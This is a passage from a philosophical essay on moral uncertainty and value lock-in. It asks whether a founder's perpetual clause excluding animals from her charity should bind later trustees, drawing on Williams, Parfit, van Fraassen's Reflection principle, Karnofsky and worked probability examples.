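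This distinction applies almost directly to the founder. She may spend this year's income on human beings because that is her best judgement. The permanent clause goes further, since it would bind the trustees even after someone had shown it to be wrong. Mill's argument doesn't fit her case exactly, because he was attacking censorship and her trustees could still debate the claims of animals freely. But they couldn't act on the outcome.

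In *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, the philosopher Evan Williams (2015) makes a stronger claim than Mill's, that present-day Western societies are probably committing some grave wrong without knowing it. To count as a moral catastrophe, the wrong must be serious (closer to death or slavery than to insult) and large in scale, and much of society must share responsibility for it.

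Williams's first argument, the *Inductive Worry*, is that nearly every other society has had horrific moral blind spots, and we have no better way of seeing our own than they had of seeing theirs. The Romans were proud of having given up human sacrifice but didn't see how wrong it was to crucify people and keep slaves. Williams adds that his own parents grew up when Americans took racial segregation for granted. He argues that if some generation ever reaches fully correct values, its parents will probably have come very close already, and his own parents' generation had not.

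Modern societies have more science, schooling and open criticism than the Romans had, and by Mill's account these are what people need to correct their errors. This is a good reason to expect fewer blind spots today. But these advantages don't remove blind spots altogether, since the Americans who took segregation for granted also had universities, laboratories and newspapers.

### How many separate mistakes are possible

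The Inductive Worry depends on a comparison with the past, but Williams's second argument, the *Disjunctive Worry*, requires only a list of things a society could be wrong about: which beings matter, what harms them, how to share resources fairly, whom to punish, whom to rescue, and what it owes to future people. In each case he looks for mistakes that would wrong roughly a million people a year or be comparably bad.

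A society could make many of these mistakes in either direction. If human fetuses have the same right to life as adults, the United States had tolerated about a million killings a year for four decades when Williams wrote. If the wrongness of killing is proportional to the victim's consciousness, and a pig is a hundredth as conscious as a person, killing a hundred million pigs a year is as bad as killing a million people. If neither fetuses nor animals matter, about a million women a year accept life-changing burdens from accidental pregnancies, presumably because their culture has wrongly taught them that they should.

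The arithmetic is simple. If someone has confidence *c* in each of *n* independent judgements, then:

chance of at least one error = 1 − cⁿ

With 90% confidence on each of ten issues, the chance that all ten judgements are right is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, which leaves a 65% chance of at least one error. Williams uses 95% confidence on fifteen issues, which gives a 46% chance that all are right.

These figures assume that the errors are independent, meaning that being wrong about one issue makes it neither more nor less likely that we are wrong about another. That is doubtful, because people form their views on many issues from the same upbringing and the same intuitions. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the outlook behind all ten judgements is badly flawed. If it is, each judgement has a 40% chance of being wrong, and if it isn't, each has a 2.5% chance. Confidence in each judgement is still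 90%, but the chance of at least one error falls to 38%:

0.2 × (1 − 0.6¹⁰) + 0.8 × (1 − 0.975¹⁰) ≈ 0.38

The possible results for ten judgements, each held with 90% confidence, cover a wide range:

| Relation between the errors | Chance of at least one | Average number, if there are any |
|---|---|---|
| They always occur together | 10% | 10 |
| They partly share a cause | 38% | 2.6 |
| They are independent | 65% | 1.5 |
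| They never occur together | 100% | 1 |

In all four cases, we should expect one error on average. When errors share a cause, a society is more likely to have none, but if it has any, it probably has several. Shared causes therefore make Williams's headline probability less secure, but they don't make the problem much smaller.

Williams thinks his own figures are too low, because he expects a full list to contain far more than fifteen issues, some with much more than a 5% chance of error. Many possible errors are also mutually exclusive, such as punishing criminals too harshly and punishing them too leniently, which raises the chance that one of them is real. There may also be issues that nobody has raised. His example is that every human brain might contain a second, subordinate consciousness that takes orders from the first.

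The calculation takes people's confidence at face value, so someone who is 99% sure about each of ten independent issues will find only about a 10% chance of being wrong on at least one. The two arguments are stronger together because the Inductive Worry adds a reason to doubt such confidence, which is that so many people who were sure of their moral views have been wrong.

Williams assumes moral realism, and he accepts that anti-realists can dismiss all the catastrophes he imagines. But anti-realists can still regret factual mistakes, and some of these catastrophes may rest on one, such as a mistake about how conscious pigs are.

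The disjunctive argument helps explain why 60% confidence is reasonable for the founder. Her clause excludes every kind of non-human being, so it is right only if each exclusion is right. If she were 90% sure about each of five kinds (mammals, birds, fish, insects, and any minds that people may one day build), and the errors were independent, she should be only 59% sure about the whole clause. But the errors would tend to go together, since most reasons for helping pigs are also reasons for helping hens. So to be 60% sure about the whole clause, she must be less than 90% sure about at least one exclusion.

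### Whether ethics is a young subject

Derek Parfit argued for optimism about non-religious ethics on the grounds that the subject is young. At the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), in passages reproduced in *Parfit on the Birth of Ethics* (2006), he claims that very few people before the recent past made it their life's work. He suggests Buddha, Confucius, a few Greeks and Romans, and later David Hume and Henry Sidgwick. After Sidgwick, several professional moral philosophers were atheists, but most of them studied the meaning of moral language and whether morality is objective, rather than which acts are right. He says many people have studied non-religious ethics systematically only since the 1960s, and he blames belief in gods for the delay. Because nobody can foresee how such a young subject will develop, he concludes, "it is not irrational to have high hopes."

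The argument supports only this modest conclusion. But if Parfit is right, the poor record of moral philosophy is weaker evidence of human limits than it seems, because most of the two thousand years hardly count.

The legal philosopher Brian Leiter (2009), in *Is "Secular Moral Theory" Really Relatively Young?*, finds the premise implausible. He points out that an introductory ethics course may begin with Aristotle, but no physics course begins with Aristotle's physics. Even if we ignore the ancients, secular ethics has a history of about 250 years, compared with about 150 for secular biology, yet he doubts that ethics has made as much progress.

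One reader who replied to Leiter defended Parfit on different grounds, suggesting that the method of moral philosophy is new. Moral philosophers now test principles against judgements about particular cases, allow their theories to be more complicated, and work on practical questions without first settling what morality is. This is a better argument than Parfit's because it identifies something that could produce results. But moral philosophers have used these methods for half a century, and the PhilPapers surveys found them still divided over the main theories.

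Michael Rosen's *Non-Religious Ethics?* (2013) disputes Parfit's view of religion. According to the main tradition of Western Christianity, God's commands coincide with what people can recognise as good through their own reasoning, which is why Catholic thinkers felt free to borrow so much from Aristotle. If so, belief in God need not have held back moral reasoning, and the decline of belief has not removed the obstacles to agreement. Secular people still disagree about life and death, justice and equality.

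Rosen seems right about the theology, but churches and courts could obstruct inquiry even when doctrine left room for it. Mill reports that in 1857 a Cornish court sentenced a man to 21 months in prison for speaking offensive words about Christianity and writing them on a gate. English courts also refused evidence from people who said they did not believe in God. Mill thought social stigma did more than the law to make people hide their opinions. A philosopher in that society could reason freely in private and still have good reason not to publish.

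Rosen also considers the reply that people now agree about more than they notice, for instance that slavery is wrong. He regards this as a huge moral improvement, but observes that people in the ancient world agreed just as widely that slavery was justifiable. Moral judgements on slavery therefore improved without any overall increase in agreement.

Rosen's most serious objection is that ethics lacks a test. Climate scientists can be confident in conclusions that much of the public rejects, because they can check their theories against evidence. Parfit relies on people's intuitive ability to recognise moral truths, and Rosen asks how anyone could tell whose intuitions are clouded, if some people's are. Pointing out that ethics is a young subject doesn't answer this objection, because a subject with no way of checking its results may not improve with age. A review of Parfit's later work in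 the London Review of Books suggests that a mature ethics might take generations to formulate. A perpetual foundation can wait that long, but waiting will help only if those generations have some way to tell good moral theories from bad ones.

Some optimists think philosophers have acquired better tools, and cite the number of recent thought experiments, which are imagined cases used to test general claims. In a 2026 count of 41 well-known thought experiments in philosophy, 13 date from before 1900, 5 from 1900 to 1959, 20 from 1960 to 1989 and 3 from 1990 onwards. About two thirds date from 1900 or later, and more than half from 1960 or later.

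A count like this can show very little. There are far more professional philosophers now than in 1800, and people today are more likely to remember recent examples. The method is much older, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thought Experiments* names Galileo, Descartes, Newton and Leibniz among its most brilliant practitioners. The 41 also seem to leave out a separate group of 38 thought experiments in ethics, the ones that matter here. And if we took the dates at face value, we would have to explain why only three examples come from the last 35 years. New examples may take decades to become famous, or philosophers may have slowed down. Even a famous thought experiment may only give philosophers something new to disagree about, as the trolley problem has.

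### Progress and random change

When we list the moral errors of the past, we judge past beliefs by present ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) explains in his post *Whither Moral Progress?* that if we measure progress only by how close people were to our own views, even a random walk, in which each change happens by chance, will look like inevitable progress.

Suppose a society has answers to a large number of yes-or-no moral questions, and each century it has a 10% chance of reversing any given answer, for no good reason. The share of today's answers that people accepted *n* centuries ago would be about ½(1 + 0.8ⁿ). That comes to 55% ten centuries ago, 66% five centuries ago and 90% one century ago. A historian who judged the past by today's answers would seem to see steady moral progress. A historian working a thousand years from now would see the same pattern, but towards the views of her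 own time, and would find that we had accepted only 55% of them.

If the founder's trustees changed their minds at random, an open clause would do harm. She is 60% confident in the restriction. The chance that the trustees' policy was right would fall to 58% after one century of random reversals and to 51% after ten. The case for an open clause therefore depends on later changes of mind being more than random drift.

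The random-walk objection is much weaker against the claim that we are in error now. People in different ages have held conflicting moral views, so they cannot all be right. If our judgement of our ancestors is broadly correct, societies often make grave moral mistakes, and ours has probably made some too. If that judgement is badly mistaken, we have already made grave mistakes. Either way, we should doubt that our present views are free of error, unless we think moral views cannot be wrong.

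To test whether moral change has a direction, a reader of Yudkowsky's post proposed taking moral judgements that have changed, starting as early in history as possible, and counting how often each one reversed. A random walk should produce more reversals than a process with a direction. The United States banned alcohol in its constitution and then repealed the ban, which looks like a reversal. The rejection of slavery has lasted much longer.

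The test is hard to carry out because societies influence one another. Forethought points out that many countries abolished slavery under pressure from Britain, so their abolitions are not independent pieces of evidence. Even a clear direction of change may not be an improvement, since fashion, wealth or conquest could push opinion the same way for centuries.

A more promising approach is to judge change by standards that do not depend on today's moral views, including those of modern liberals. Another of Yudkowsky's readers imagined people who have always believed that beings with minds and emotional lives like their own deserve equal treatment. After several centuries, they discover that a group they had excluded fits this description and change how they treat it, so they have improved by a standard they already held. A third reader suggested asking whether people now have fewer circular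 preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

Buchanan and Powell make this approach more systematic by dividing moral progress into types. People can comply better with norms they already accept, reason better about moral questions, form better moral concepts, or correct their views about who has moral standing. They can also stop condemning something harmless, such as lending money at interest, or start condemning something they had wrongly allowed. We can often check the first two types without assuming that our own values are correct. Changes in views about moral standing, the type most relevant to the founder's clause, are harder to check this way, although they too may depend on a fact that people have learned.

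Buchanan and Powell also argue that humans evolved to be wary of outsiders when they face threats such as disease or violent competition, but can extend their concern more widely when life is secure. On this account, the growth of concern for outsiders is more than luck, but it could reverse. The founder's trustees might widen the class of beneficiaries in a peaceful century and narrow it in a dangerous one.

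Hanno Sauer is more optimistic. In *Moral Teleology* (2023), he argues that social mechanisms consistently push societies with the right institutions towards moral improvement, so moral change can have a direction that nobody planned. If he is right, the founder has some reason to trust later trustees even though nobody has found a test for moral truth. But a mechanism answers the random-walk objection only if it favours better moral views because they are better. If people adopt a view because its supporters are rich or win wars, the mechanism explains the direction of change but gives no reason to welcome it.

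### Rival explanations of past progress

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* discusses the causes of moral progress to date. Surveys find that as societies industrialise, they generally shift from traditional values to more secular ones, and from a concern with survival to a concern with self-expression. Even most dictatorships now claim to be democracies, which would have seemed bizarre two hundred years ago. This trend might continue, but the essay offers three explanations on which it might not.

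One possibility is that there has been only one big wave of liberal opinion, and that it depended on accidents. If China had industrialised first, modern values might be less individualistic, and if Germany had won the Second World War, they might be much more authoritarian. We would then have approved of those values too, since we would have grown up with them. Another possibility is that liberal values spread because they suit industrial economies, in which case they may fade when economies change. Countries may also have adopted similar values because doing so made trade easier and war less likely.

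These explanations are compatible with real improvement. Women gained the vote partly because of accidents, and the change was still good. But each explanation makes past improvement weaker evidence of future improvement, since the accident may not recur and the economic conditions may not last. A single wave is also a very small sample to infer a general tendency from.

The essay also argues that people tend to overrate the record, partly because naming a moral decline often means defending an unpopular view. In its example, a total utilitarian, who wants the greatest possible sum of well-being, might regard the fall in family size as an enormous loss because it has left far fewer people to enjoy life in rich democracies, but many others would disagree. The treatment of animals is more troubling because it matters on many moral views. Factory farms did not exist in 1900, and by 2025 they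 were slaughtering more than 70 billion land animals a year.

This is a problem for anyone who expects moral opinion to correct the founder's clause. As people in Western societies became more willing to accept that animals matter, they also supported a system that treats far more animals far worse than before. Her trustees might come to believe that animals deserve their help and still be as slow to spend money on them as most people are to stop eating meat.

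Victims of discrimination and cruelty often drove past moral progress themselves by protesting, going on strike, building movements and arguing their case. Chickens can't do any of this, and neither can people who will never exist unless others choose to create them. Forethought adds that people may one day design digital minds that never complain about being made to serve. The founder's clause mainly excludes beings who cannot speak for themselves, so the successes of past movements are a poor guide to how quickly anyone would correct it.

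Yet some people did campaign for others. Buchanan and Powell emphasize that many people have come to care about animals, which have nothing to offer in return and no power to retaliate. That change would be hard to explain if moral concern expanded only when the excluded group could bargain for it. Concern for animals has so far changed opinions more than conduct, but moral concern can evidently expand without pressure from the victims.

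Even when someone discovers a mistake, society may not act on it. Williams imagines that a philosopher knows that people ought to protect conscious beings, a scientist knows that dolphins are conscious, and an engineer knows how to make fishing nets that don't harm them. The dolphins benefit only once someone combines this knowledge and gets it to the fishermen, or to a legislature that can regulate them. He fears that our society is not good at this. Many people still reject scientific claims that nearly all experts accept, and in ethics there is no such agreement among experts.

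Mill was similarly cautious about how quickly truth prevails. He denied that truth always triumphs over persecution, noting that the Reformation broke out at least twenty times before Luther and that the authorities put it down each time. He thought the real advantage of a true opinion is that people will generally rediscover it over the ages, until it appears at a time when its opponents fail to suppress it. A perpetual foundation might benefit from that slow process, but only if people remain free to look for the truth and, in ethics, are also able to recognise it.

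The founder has one advantage over the Romans. Her society may have other blind spots, but people in it have already raised the question of animals' moral status. Many professional philosophers reject eating meat, and advocates have been making the case for animals for decades. If her restriction is a mistake, the arguments against it are probably in print, and her trustees would mainly have to judge them well and be willing to act on them.

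## What further reasoning can be expected to change

If the trustees kept reading and arguing for another century, they would probably understand the question of animals better than the founder does, but they might still keep her restriction. The argument against lock-in assumes that as moral philosophy becomes more sophisticated, people will also come to different conclusions.

### Four results of moral reasoning

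The trustees could arrive at a new principle, meaning a general moral claim that nobody holds today. They could apply an old principle to cases people had overlooked. For example, they might already believe that a charity should relieve suffering wherever it can, and then notice that this includes the suffering of hens. They could become much more or less confident in a judgement. Or they could find better reasons for their original verdict and hold it as firmly as before. Only the last of these would give them no new moral conclusion.

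Someone can find better reasons for a view without becoming more confident in it. This happens when opponents improve their arguments just as fast, as in the sophisticated disagreement that Chalmers describes. It also happens when someone replaces a bad argument with a good one. The founder might be 60% confident in the clause today because of what her parents taught her, and still 60% confident in ten years, but by then because she has weighed forty arguments. The next argument she hears after that will probably move her less than it would today.

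Philosophers disagree about whether to count such gains as moral progress. Lumer's *Moral progress* treats improvements in moral theory as one type of progress and improvements in moral systems and action as another. Buchanan and Powell suspect that better concepts and reasoning are only progress in knowledge, unless they also improve people's compliance with moral norms, their motives or their virtues. Buchanan and Powell's standard suits the founder's problem better, because animals gain nothing from a trustee who understands their claims perfectly but is not allowed to spend money on them.

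### Whether there are new moral ideas to find

The philosopher Michele Moody-Adams (1999), in *The Idea of Moral Progress*, doubts that moral progress ever depends on fundamentally new ideas. She thinks people's moral beliefs improve when they understand existing concepts, such as justice and compassion, more deeply. People could not, in her view, absorb or widely spread an insight that required a totally new moral concept. She therefore thinks past societies went wrong because they refused to examine their own practices critically, not because they lacked some moral idea.

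Much of the history fits her view. Campaigners against slavery, for women's rights and for animals have all made much the same argument, that the excluded group does not differ in any morally relevant way from those who already count. Sometimes people don't even need an argument. During the Second World War, some villagers were talking of throwing a small Jewish girl, Renée Lindenberg, into a well, when a woman remarked that the girl was not a dog after all. They let her live. The villagers already had a principle that protected her but had failed to apply it to her, so they didn't need a new one.

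But the woman's remark worked because the villagers already distinguished between people and dogs, and the founder's clause makes a very similar distinction. Her trustees could apply it flawlessly and never help an animal. To change the clause, they would have to reconsider which beings count. Moody-Adams could describe this as a deeper understanding of justice, though to the founder it might look like a new principle.

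Thomas Nagel scorns the idea that we already know the basic principles of morality and only have trouble interpreting and applying them. In a passage from *The View from Nowhere* quoted by the philosopher Stan Godlovitch, he calls it "one of the most fantastic conceits to which our conceited species has been drawn." But this is only an opinion. A counterexample to Moody-Adams's view would have to be a concept that people once lacked and needed.

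Sexual harassment is probably the best candidate for a new moral concept. From 1969, women in American feminist groups met to compare experiences that many of them had blamed on personal failure. They found how much they had in common and named the wrongs they had suffered. People could then report harassment, measure it and make laws against it. Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* presents Matthew Congdon's book *Moral Articulation*, which discusses this concept along with "genocide", "racism" and "hate speech". Congdon thinks such concepts both describe existing wrongs and change how people live, so that people partly create the moral reality the concepts describe. He rejects Moody-Adams's assumption that the fundamental moral concepts have always been available.

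Moody-Adams could reply that harassment is a kind of injustice, which is an old idea, but nobody could have worked out from that idea alone what harassment typically looks like or what allows it to continue. Her explanation of past failures also seems incomplete. For much of history, people regarded slavery as part of nature, not as an institution that human beings had made and could abolish. Buchanan and Powell add that when a society bars women from education, women have little chance to show what they can do, so everyday experience seems to confirm that they are less able. Someone in that society could examine its practices honestly and still get the wrong answer.

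The disagreement is narrower than it appears. Moody-Adams rules out only *totally* new concepts, and sexual harassment isn't one, since anyone can explain it in familiar words. Even if she is right, the argument against lock-in can succeed, because people can reach new moral conclusions using only old concepts. But the founder should then expect her trustees to apply old principles to new cases, or to become more or less confident in those principles, rather than to find a principle that would astonish her.

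Moody-Adams also holds that people improve their practices by acting on what they already understand. *Moral progress in beliefs and practices*, a post on the blog Justice Everywhere, challenges this. If people sometimes have to act differently before they understand why they should, the clause would make itself harder to correct, because trustees who had never made a grant for animals could not learn from having made one.

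### Expecting to change one's mind

The founder can expect to change her mind without having any reason to change it now, as long as she does not know in which direction she will move. This follows from a basic result in probability theory:

P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E)

Here H is the claim that the restriction is right, E is evidence she may come across, and P(H | E) is how confident she should be in H if she does. Her present confidence is therefore the average of her possible future levels of confidence, weighted by how likely each is. This is called *conservation of expected evidence*. The entry *Conservation of Expected Evidence* on the discussion site LessWrong explains that a small chance of a large change in one direction has to balance a large chance of a small change in the other.

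Suppose the founder is about to read a long book against her restriction. She thinks there is a 25% chance that it contains an argument strong enough to cut her confidence from 60% to 30%. If it doesn't, her confidence should rise to 70%, since 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 0.7 = 0.6. So if a good critic fails to produce a strong objection, that is weak evidence for the restriction.

Friedrich Spee, a seventeenth-century priest who heard the confessions of many people accused of witchcraft, noticed that accusers took whatever the accused said or did as proof of guilt. You are not testing a belief if every possible result would make you more confident in it. The founder would make the same mistake if she decided in advance that trustees who came to agree with her had seen the truth and that those who came to disagree had followed a fashion.

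The equation assumes perfectly consistent beliefs. Someone with such beliefs would see everything that follows from them, so no argument from premises she already accepted could surprise her. But real people often change their minds just by thinking. We can still use the equation if we treat the discovery of an argument as evidence. E could be "someone produces an objection that I cannot answer", and the founder can give that a probability without knowing what the objection will be. She can even allow for new principles that she cannot yet state. The method becomes very rough if the new ideas would change what she means by the question. Buchanan and Powell think this could happen, because people may come to understand morality in radically different ways and nobody can predict where critical reflection will lead.

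### When to trust a later opinion

So far we have assumed that the founder will respond to evidence as she should. Whether she should trust what she will *actually* believe later is a separate problem. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen (1995), in *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens*, defends a principle called *Reflection*, which he first proposed in 1984. In its original form it is:

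C₀(A | C₁(A) = r) = r

If the founder learned only that she would be 30% confident in the restriction ten years from now, she should be 30% confident in it today. It follows that her confidence today should equal the average of the levels she might have later, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is.

In 1995 van Fraassen argued for a looser version of his reflection principle, which requires only that a person's present opinion lie within the range of opinions she may come to hold. He imagines a weather forecaster who announces at 6 p.m. that the chance of rain is 50%, although his procedures guarantee that his 8 a.m. forecast will be below 20% whatever data arrive overnight. Something is clearly wrong with the evening forecast, and we can tell this before morning.

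Van Fraassen originally defended Reflection with an argument about bets. His simplest illustration is a boy called Pierino, who thinks one block is worth three marbles but knows that in a year he will think one marble is worth three blocks. So he would sell three marbles for one block now and buy them back for nine blocks next year, which would leave him eight blocks poorer. By 1995 van Fraassen no longer wanted to rely on such arguments, because they rest on a theory of decisions that may be too simple.

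Critics of Reflection mostly described people in the position of Ulysses, who knew that the sirens' song would disturb his judgement and had his crew tie him to the mast. Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, sorts the counterexamples into six types. Each could have a counterpart at the foundation:

| Type | Example | Possible counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Future irrationality | You will take a drug that makes people 99% sure they can fly | The trustees panic |
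| Memory loss | You are eating spaghetti, but will later remember only that you have it one night in ten | The trustees lose the founder's notes |
| Apparent memory loss | You travel through mountains, but will later be unable to rule out that someone gave you false memories of them | The trustees cannot tell whether the notes are genuine |
| Future misleading evidence | An eloquent magician can convince you that he knows how a coin landed | A gifted campaigner wins the trustees over with bad evidence |
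| Current misleading evidence | You seem to have made a discovery, but most scientists like you later come to doubt theirs | The founder's reasons resemble others that later failed |
| Changed standards | You may join a university where the professors think people can choose what to believe | The trustees start believing whatever suits them |

In most of these cases the later opinion is less well supported than the present one, so it would be foolish to adopt it early. The founder's clause restrains the trustees in advance, as the ropes restrained Ulysses. If she had good reason to expect that they would be misled, she would have good reason to limit what they could do.

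The case of the scientist is less convincing. Briggs thinks that the scientist should stand by her hypothesis until the contrary evidence arrives. But suppose 80% of such discoveries fail, and she has no reason to think hers is special. Then the failure rate is already evidence against her hypothesis. If a failure would leave her 1% confident and a success 95% confident, she should now be about 20% confident, as Reflection requires. *Diachronic Dutch Books*, a reply to Briggs, also holds that many of the counterexamples to Reflection need adjusting before they work. Similarly, if the founder believes that societies have usually come to regret excluding whole groups from moral concern, she should already have allowed for this when she arrived at 60%.

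Briggs's solution is that people should obey Reflection only if they are certain that they will receive true evidence and *conditionalize* on it, which means giving each claim the confidence they previously thought it should have if that evidence turned up. Nobody can be completely certain of this, but someone who is nearly certain should come close to obeying the principle. Spohn's *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle* (2023) takes the original principle to cover learning and other favourable changes, and adds a backward-looking principle for changes such as forgetting.

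To apply Briggs's condition, suppose the founder thinks there is a 75% chance that the future board will reason well, and expects its confidence in her restriction to average 60% if it does. She thinks there is a 25% chance that a faction will take over the board and reject the restriction whatever the evidence. She should then expect the board's confidence to be 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0, or 45%. She should not lower her own confidence to 45%, because the 15-point difference comes entirely from her distrust of the faction and has nothing to do with animals.

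### Why foreseeable conclusions should not wait

If the founder can already tell that good reasoning will lead people to reject her restriction, she should reject it now. She either has the reasons herself or has evidence that they exist, so she gains nothing by waiting for someone to write them down.

This limits what the argument against lock-in can support. Someone might tell her that later generations are bound to condemn eating meat, so she should write animals into the charter. If the prediction depends on good arguments against eating meat, those arguments already count today, and she can weigh them without thinking about the future. If it depends on meat substitutes becoming cheap, it may well be correct, but it gives her no moral reason to include animals. Because moral philosophy will continue, she has a reason to let trustees revise the clause, but this doesn't support any particular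 revision.

The founder can meanwhile go on acting on what she believes. Stokes (2017) argues in *Towards a new epistemology of moral progress* that a successful theory of moral progress has to let people revise their moral beliefs without making those beliefs "disobligating", or no longer binding on the people who hold them. He thinks the pragmatist Richard Rorty's account fails this test. The founder passes it if she follows Mill in acting on her best judgement while leaving it open to correction.

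### The founder's chances of a changed verdict

The founder can now estimate how likely further reasoning is to overturn her restriction. All the numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured them. She gives a probability of 0.8 to human philosophy not being at its ceiling. If it isn't, she gives 0.7 to serious moral reasoning continuing. If that happens too, she gives 0.6 to its overturning her verdict, by which she means that her confidence in the restriction would fall from 0.6 to 0.4 if she could follow the reasoning. The chance of all three is:

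0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.336

Each step is more likely than not, but the chance that her verdict will change is only about one in three. Anyone who infers "our verdict will change" directly from "philosophy has not reached its limit" is in effect using a probability of 0.8 when it should be 0.336.

The complete set of possibilities is:

| What happens | Probability | Her confidence afterwards | Probability × confidence |
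|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy is at its ceiling | 0.200 | 0.6 | 0.1200 |
| It could improve, but serious reasoning stops | 0.240 | 0.6 | 0.1440 |
| Reasoning continues and overturns her verdict | 0.336 | 0.4 | 0.1344 |
| Reasoning continues and her verdict survives | 0.224 | 0.9 | 0.2016 |
| Total | 1.000 | | 0.6000 |

Her confidence stays at 0.6 with probability 0.44, and the average is still 0.6. She has a 56% chance of reaching a new moral conclusion, because a rise from 0.6 to 0.9 also counts as one. That rise would be valuable to her but would give her no reason to change the clause.

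She cannot choose these numbers independently, because her possible future levels of confidence, weighted by their probabilities, must average to her current confidence of 0.6. If she thinks continued reasoning has a 0.6 chance of lowering her confidence to 0.4, she must expect it to raise her confidence to 0.9 whenever her verdict survives. With the same drop to 0.4, the chance of being overturned can be at most two thirds. If it were 0.8, her confidence would have to rise to 1.4 in the remaining cases, which is impossible.

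Changing one number at a time gives these results:

| Number changed | Lower value | Chance of a changed verdict | Higher value | Chance of a changed verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy is not at its ceiling (0.8) | 0.5 | 0.210 | 1 | 0.420 |
| Serious reasoning continues (0.7) | 0.4 | 0.192 | 1 | 0.480 |
| It overturns her verdict (0.6) | 0.3 | 0.168 | 0.65 | 0.364 |

The figure of 0.6 for overturning her verdict may be too high, since the PhilPapers surveys suggest that philosophers rarely change their minds, at least over eleven years. If the figure were 0.3, her confidence would rise only to about 0.69 if the verdict survived, so she would learn less from either result.

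None of these changes alone makes a changed verdict more likely than not. If the chance of overturning stays at 0.6, the chances of room to improve and of continued reasoning have to multiply to more than about 0.83 to bring the chance of a changed verdict above 0.5. For example, with 0.95 for room to improve and 0.9 for continued reasoning, the chance of a changed verdict is 0.513. The founder would have to be nearly sure both that moral philosophy can still improve and that people will keep working on it.

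## When later conclusions deserve deference

The founder estimated a one-in-three chance that reasoning she could follow herself would overturn her verdict. But most of that reasoning will take place after her death, and the trustees will reach their verdict without her. Before she leaves the decision to them, she needs to know what would make their judgement better than hers.

### Later and better informed

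In *Future-proof ethics*, Holden Karnofsky (2022), a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, looks for a way of making decisions that will still look good after a great deal of moral progress, whether society's or one's own. A common objection was that future people will simply have different views from ours, as we have different views from our ancestors, so their approval is worth nothing. Karnofsky replied in *"Moral progress" vs. the simple passage of time* that he counts a change in accepted morality as progress only if you yourself have good reason to consider it an improvement, for instance because it comes from better knowledge and reasoning.

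So what the trustees will believe in a hundred years may differ from what the founder would believe if she learned more and thought for longer. As Briggs's cases showed, the later opinion can be the worse informed of the two.

Karnofsky's reply also has a risk. If the founder counts a change as progress only when she already likes the result, she repeats the mistake of the witchcraft accusers whom Spee described. So she has to judge how the later people arrived at their view. Karnofsky lists several things that distort moral intuitions: people believe what is convenient for them, adopt what is fashionable, mistake their disgust at unfamiliar people for moral insight, and judge complicated situations badly. He proposes relying on a few general principles that have survived a lot of scrutiny and deriving the rest from them, roughly as scientists do with laws of nature.

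One of Karnofsky's principles is *sentientism*, the view that any being capable of pleasure or suffering counts morally. The founder's clause would be wrong on this view. In its favour, Karnofsky cites Jeremy Bentham (1747–1832), who held a similar view and supported equal rights for women, the abolition of slavery and the decriminalisation of homosexual acts long before most people did. This is some evidence that the method works, though Bentham is only one thinker, and we remember him partly because so many of his causes won. In any case, the founder can examine sentientism today, so it gives her no reason to wait.

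A process of moral change can also start out reliable and later become unreliable. Moral beliefs may spread partly because they help people live well and partly because they sound good and are pleasant to hold. People in a poor farming village who adopt a foolish rule about sharing grain will soon go hungry, but people in a rich society can hold a pleasant, harmful belief for generations. Under this objection, unlike the random-walk objection, past changes may have been real improvements, but whatever caused them will not keep producing improvements.

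Here is a simple model of how that could happen. The trustees receive a hundred proposals and adopt the one that seems most convincing. How convincing a proposal seems is the sum of its real merit and its presentation, which vary independently and follow a bell curve. On average, a proposal's merit is then this share of its apparent strength:

variance of merit ÷ (variance of merit + variance of presentation)

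If merit and presentation each have a standard deviation of 1, the share is one half. The most convincing of the hundred proposals scores about 3.5 on average, and its real merit is about 1.8. If campaigners become so skilled that the standard deviation of presentation rises to 3, the share falls to a tenth. The winning proposal then scores about 7.9, but its merit is only about 0.8, so the trustees would feel much surer than before about a much worse choice.

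They would still do better than picking proposals at random, since random picks would have an average merit of zero. This would not be guaranteed if some features that made a proposal attractive also made it worse.

The worry applies less to a single person over a decade than to a board over two centuries, which is more like a society. If the founder changes her mind by next year, it will probably be because she has read, talked and seen more, and she could check whether anything else influenced her.

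### Deference with and without moral truth

How much a later conclusion should count also depends on what morality is. A moral realist who is unsure what is right should treat later opinions as evidence, giving more weight to those that are more reliable. Karnofsky describes realists who say they care only about what is objectively right and have no interest in what future people think. Their lack of interest would make sense if they already knew what was right.

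Suppose the founder could learn that a future board had dropped her restriction. She is 60% confident in it now. What she should think afterwards depends on how likely the board was to drop it if it was wrong, compared with how likely it was to drop it if it was right:

| Chance of dropping it if it is wrong | Chance of dropping it if it is right | Her confidence in it afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 27% |
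| 90% | 70% | 54% |
| 70% | 70% | 60% |

The second board is the most likely to correct a mistake, but she learns little from its verdict because it would probably have dropped a sound rule too. She should ignore the third board because it is following fashion.

For an anti-realist, there is no independent truth for the board to track. Many anti-realists say that what is valuable for a person is whatever an idealised version of that person would value. Joe Carlsmith's *On the limits of idealized values* (2021) calls this view *idealizing subjectivism*. On this view, people can still be mistaken about what is valuable for them. In one of Carlsmith's cases, Alfred wants his new puppy to be happy, but the puppy is a simple robot that feels nothing. In another, Denny is about to spend $10,000 on a grand piano, but he would give the money to a malaria charity if he vividly imagined the lives it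 would save. If the founder thinks of hens as machines, she could be making the reverse of Alfred's mistake.

On this view, the trustees' verdict matters to her only as evidence of what her idealised self would think. Even if they knew all the facts and reasoned perfectly, they could disagree with that self because they started from different values, and nobody would be mistaken. She therefore has good reason to defer to them about what hens can feel, but less reason to defer about how much those feelings matter.

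Karnofsky calls his position "moral quasi-realism", though philosophers already use "quasi-realism" for a different view, on which moral judgements express attitudes but people may still properly call them true. He doesn't think morality is objective, but he cares a great deal about what he would think after more learning and reflection. He compares morality to taste in art, which he considers subjective even though he would like his own to improve. A founder who agreed with him would treat the trustees as a novice treats a critic who has seen far more paintings. The novice expects to learn from the critic but doesn't expect all good critics to agree.

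Only someone Karnofsky calls a super-anti-realist would find none of this useful. Such a person thinks there is nothing interesting to say about how to improve a moral view. On this view, the founder has no reason to defer to the trustees, or even to herself in ten years.

### Whether good reasoners would end up agreeing

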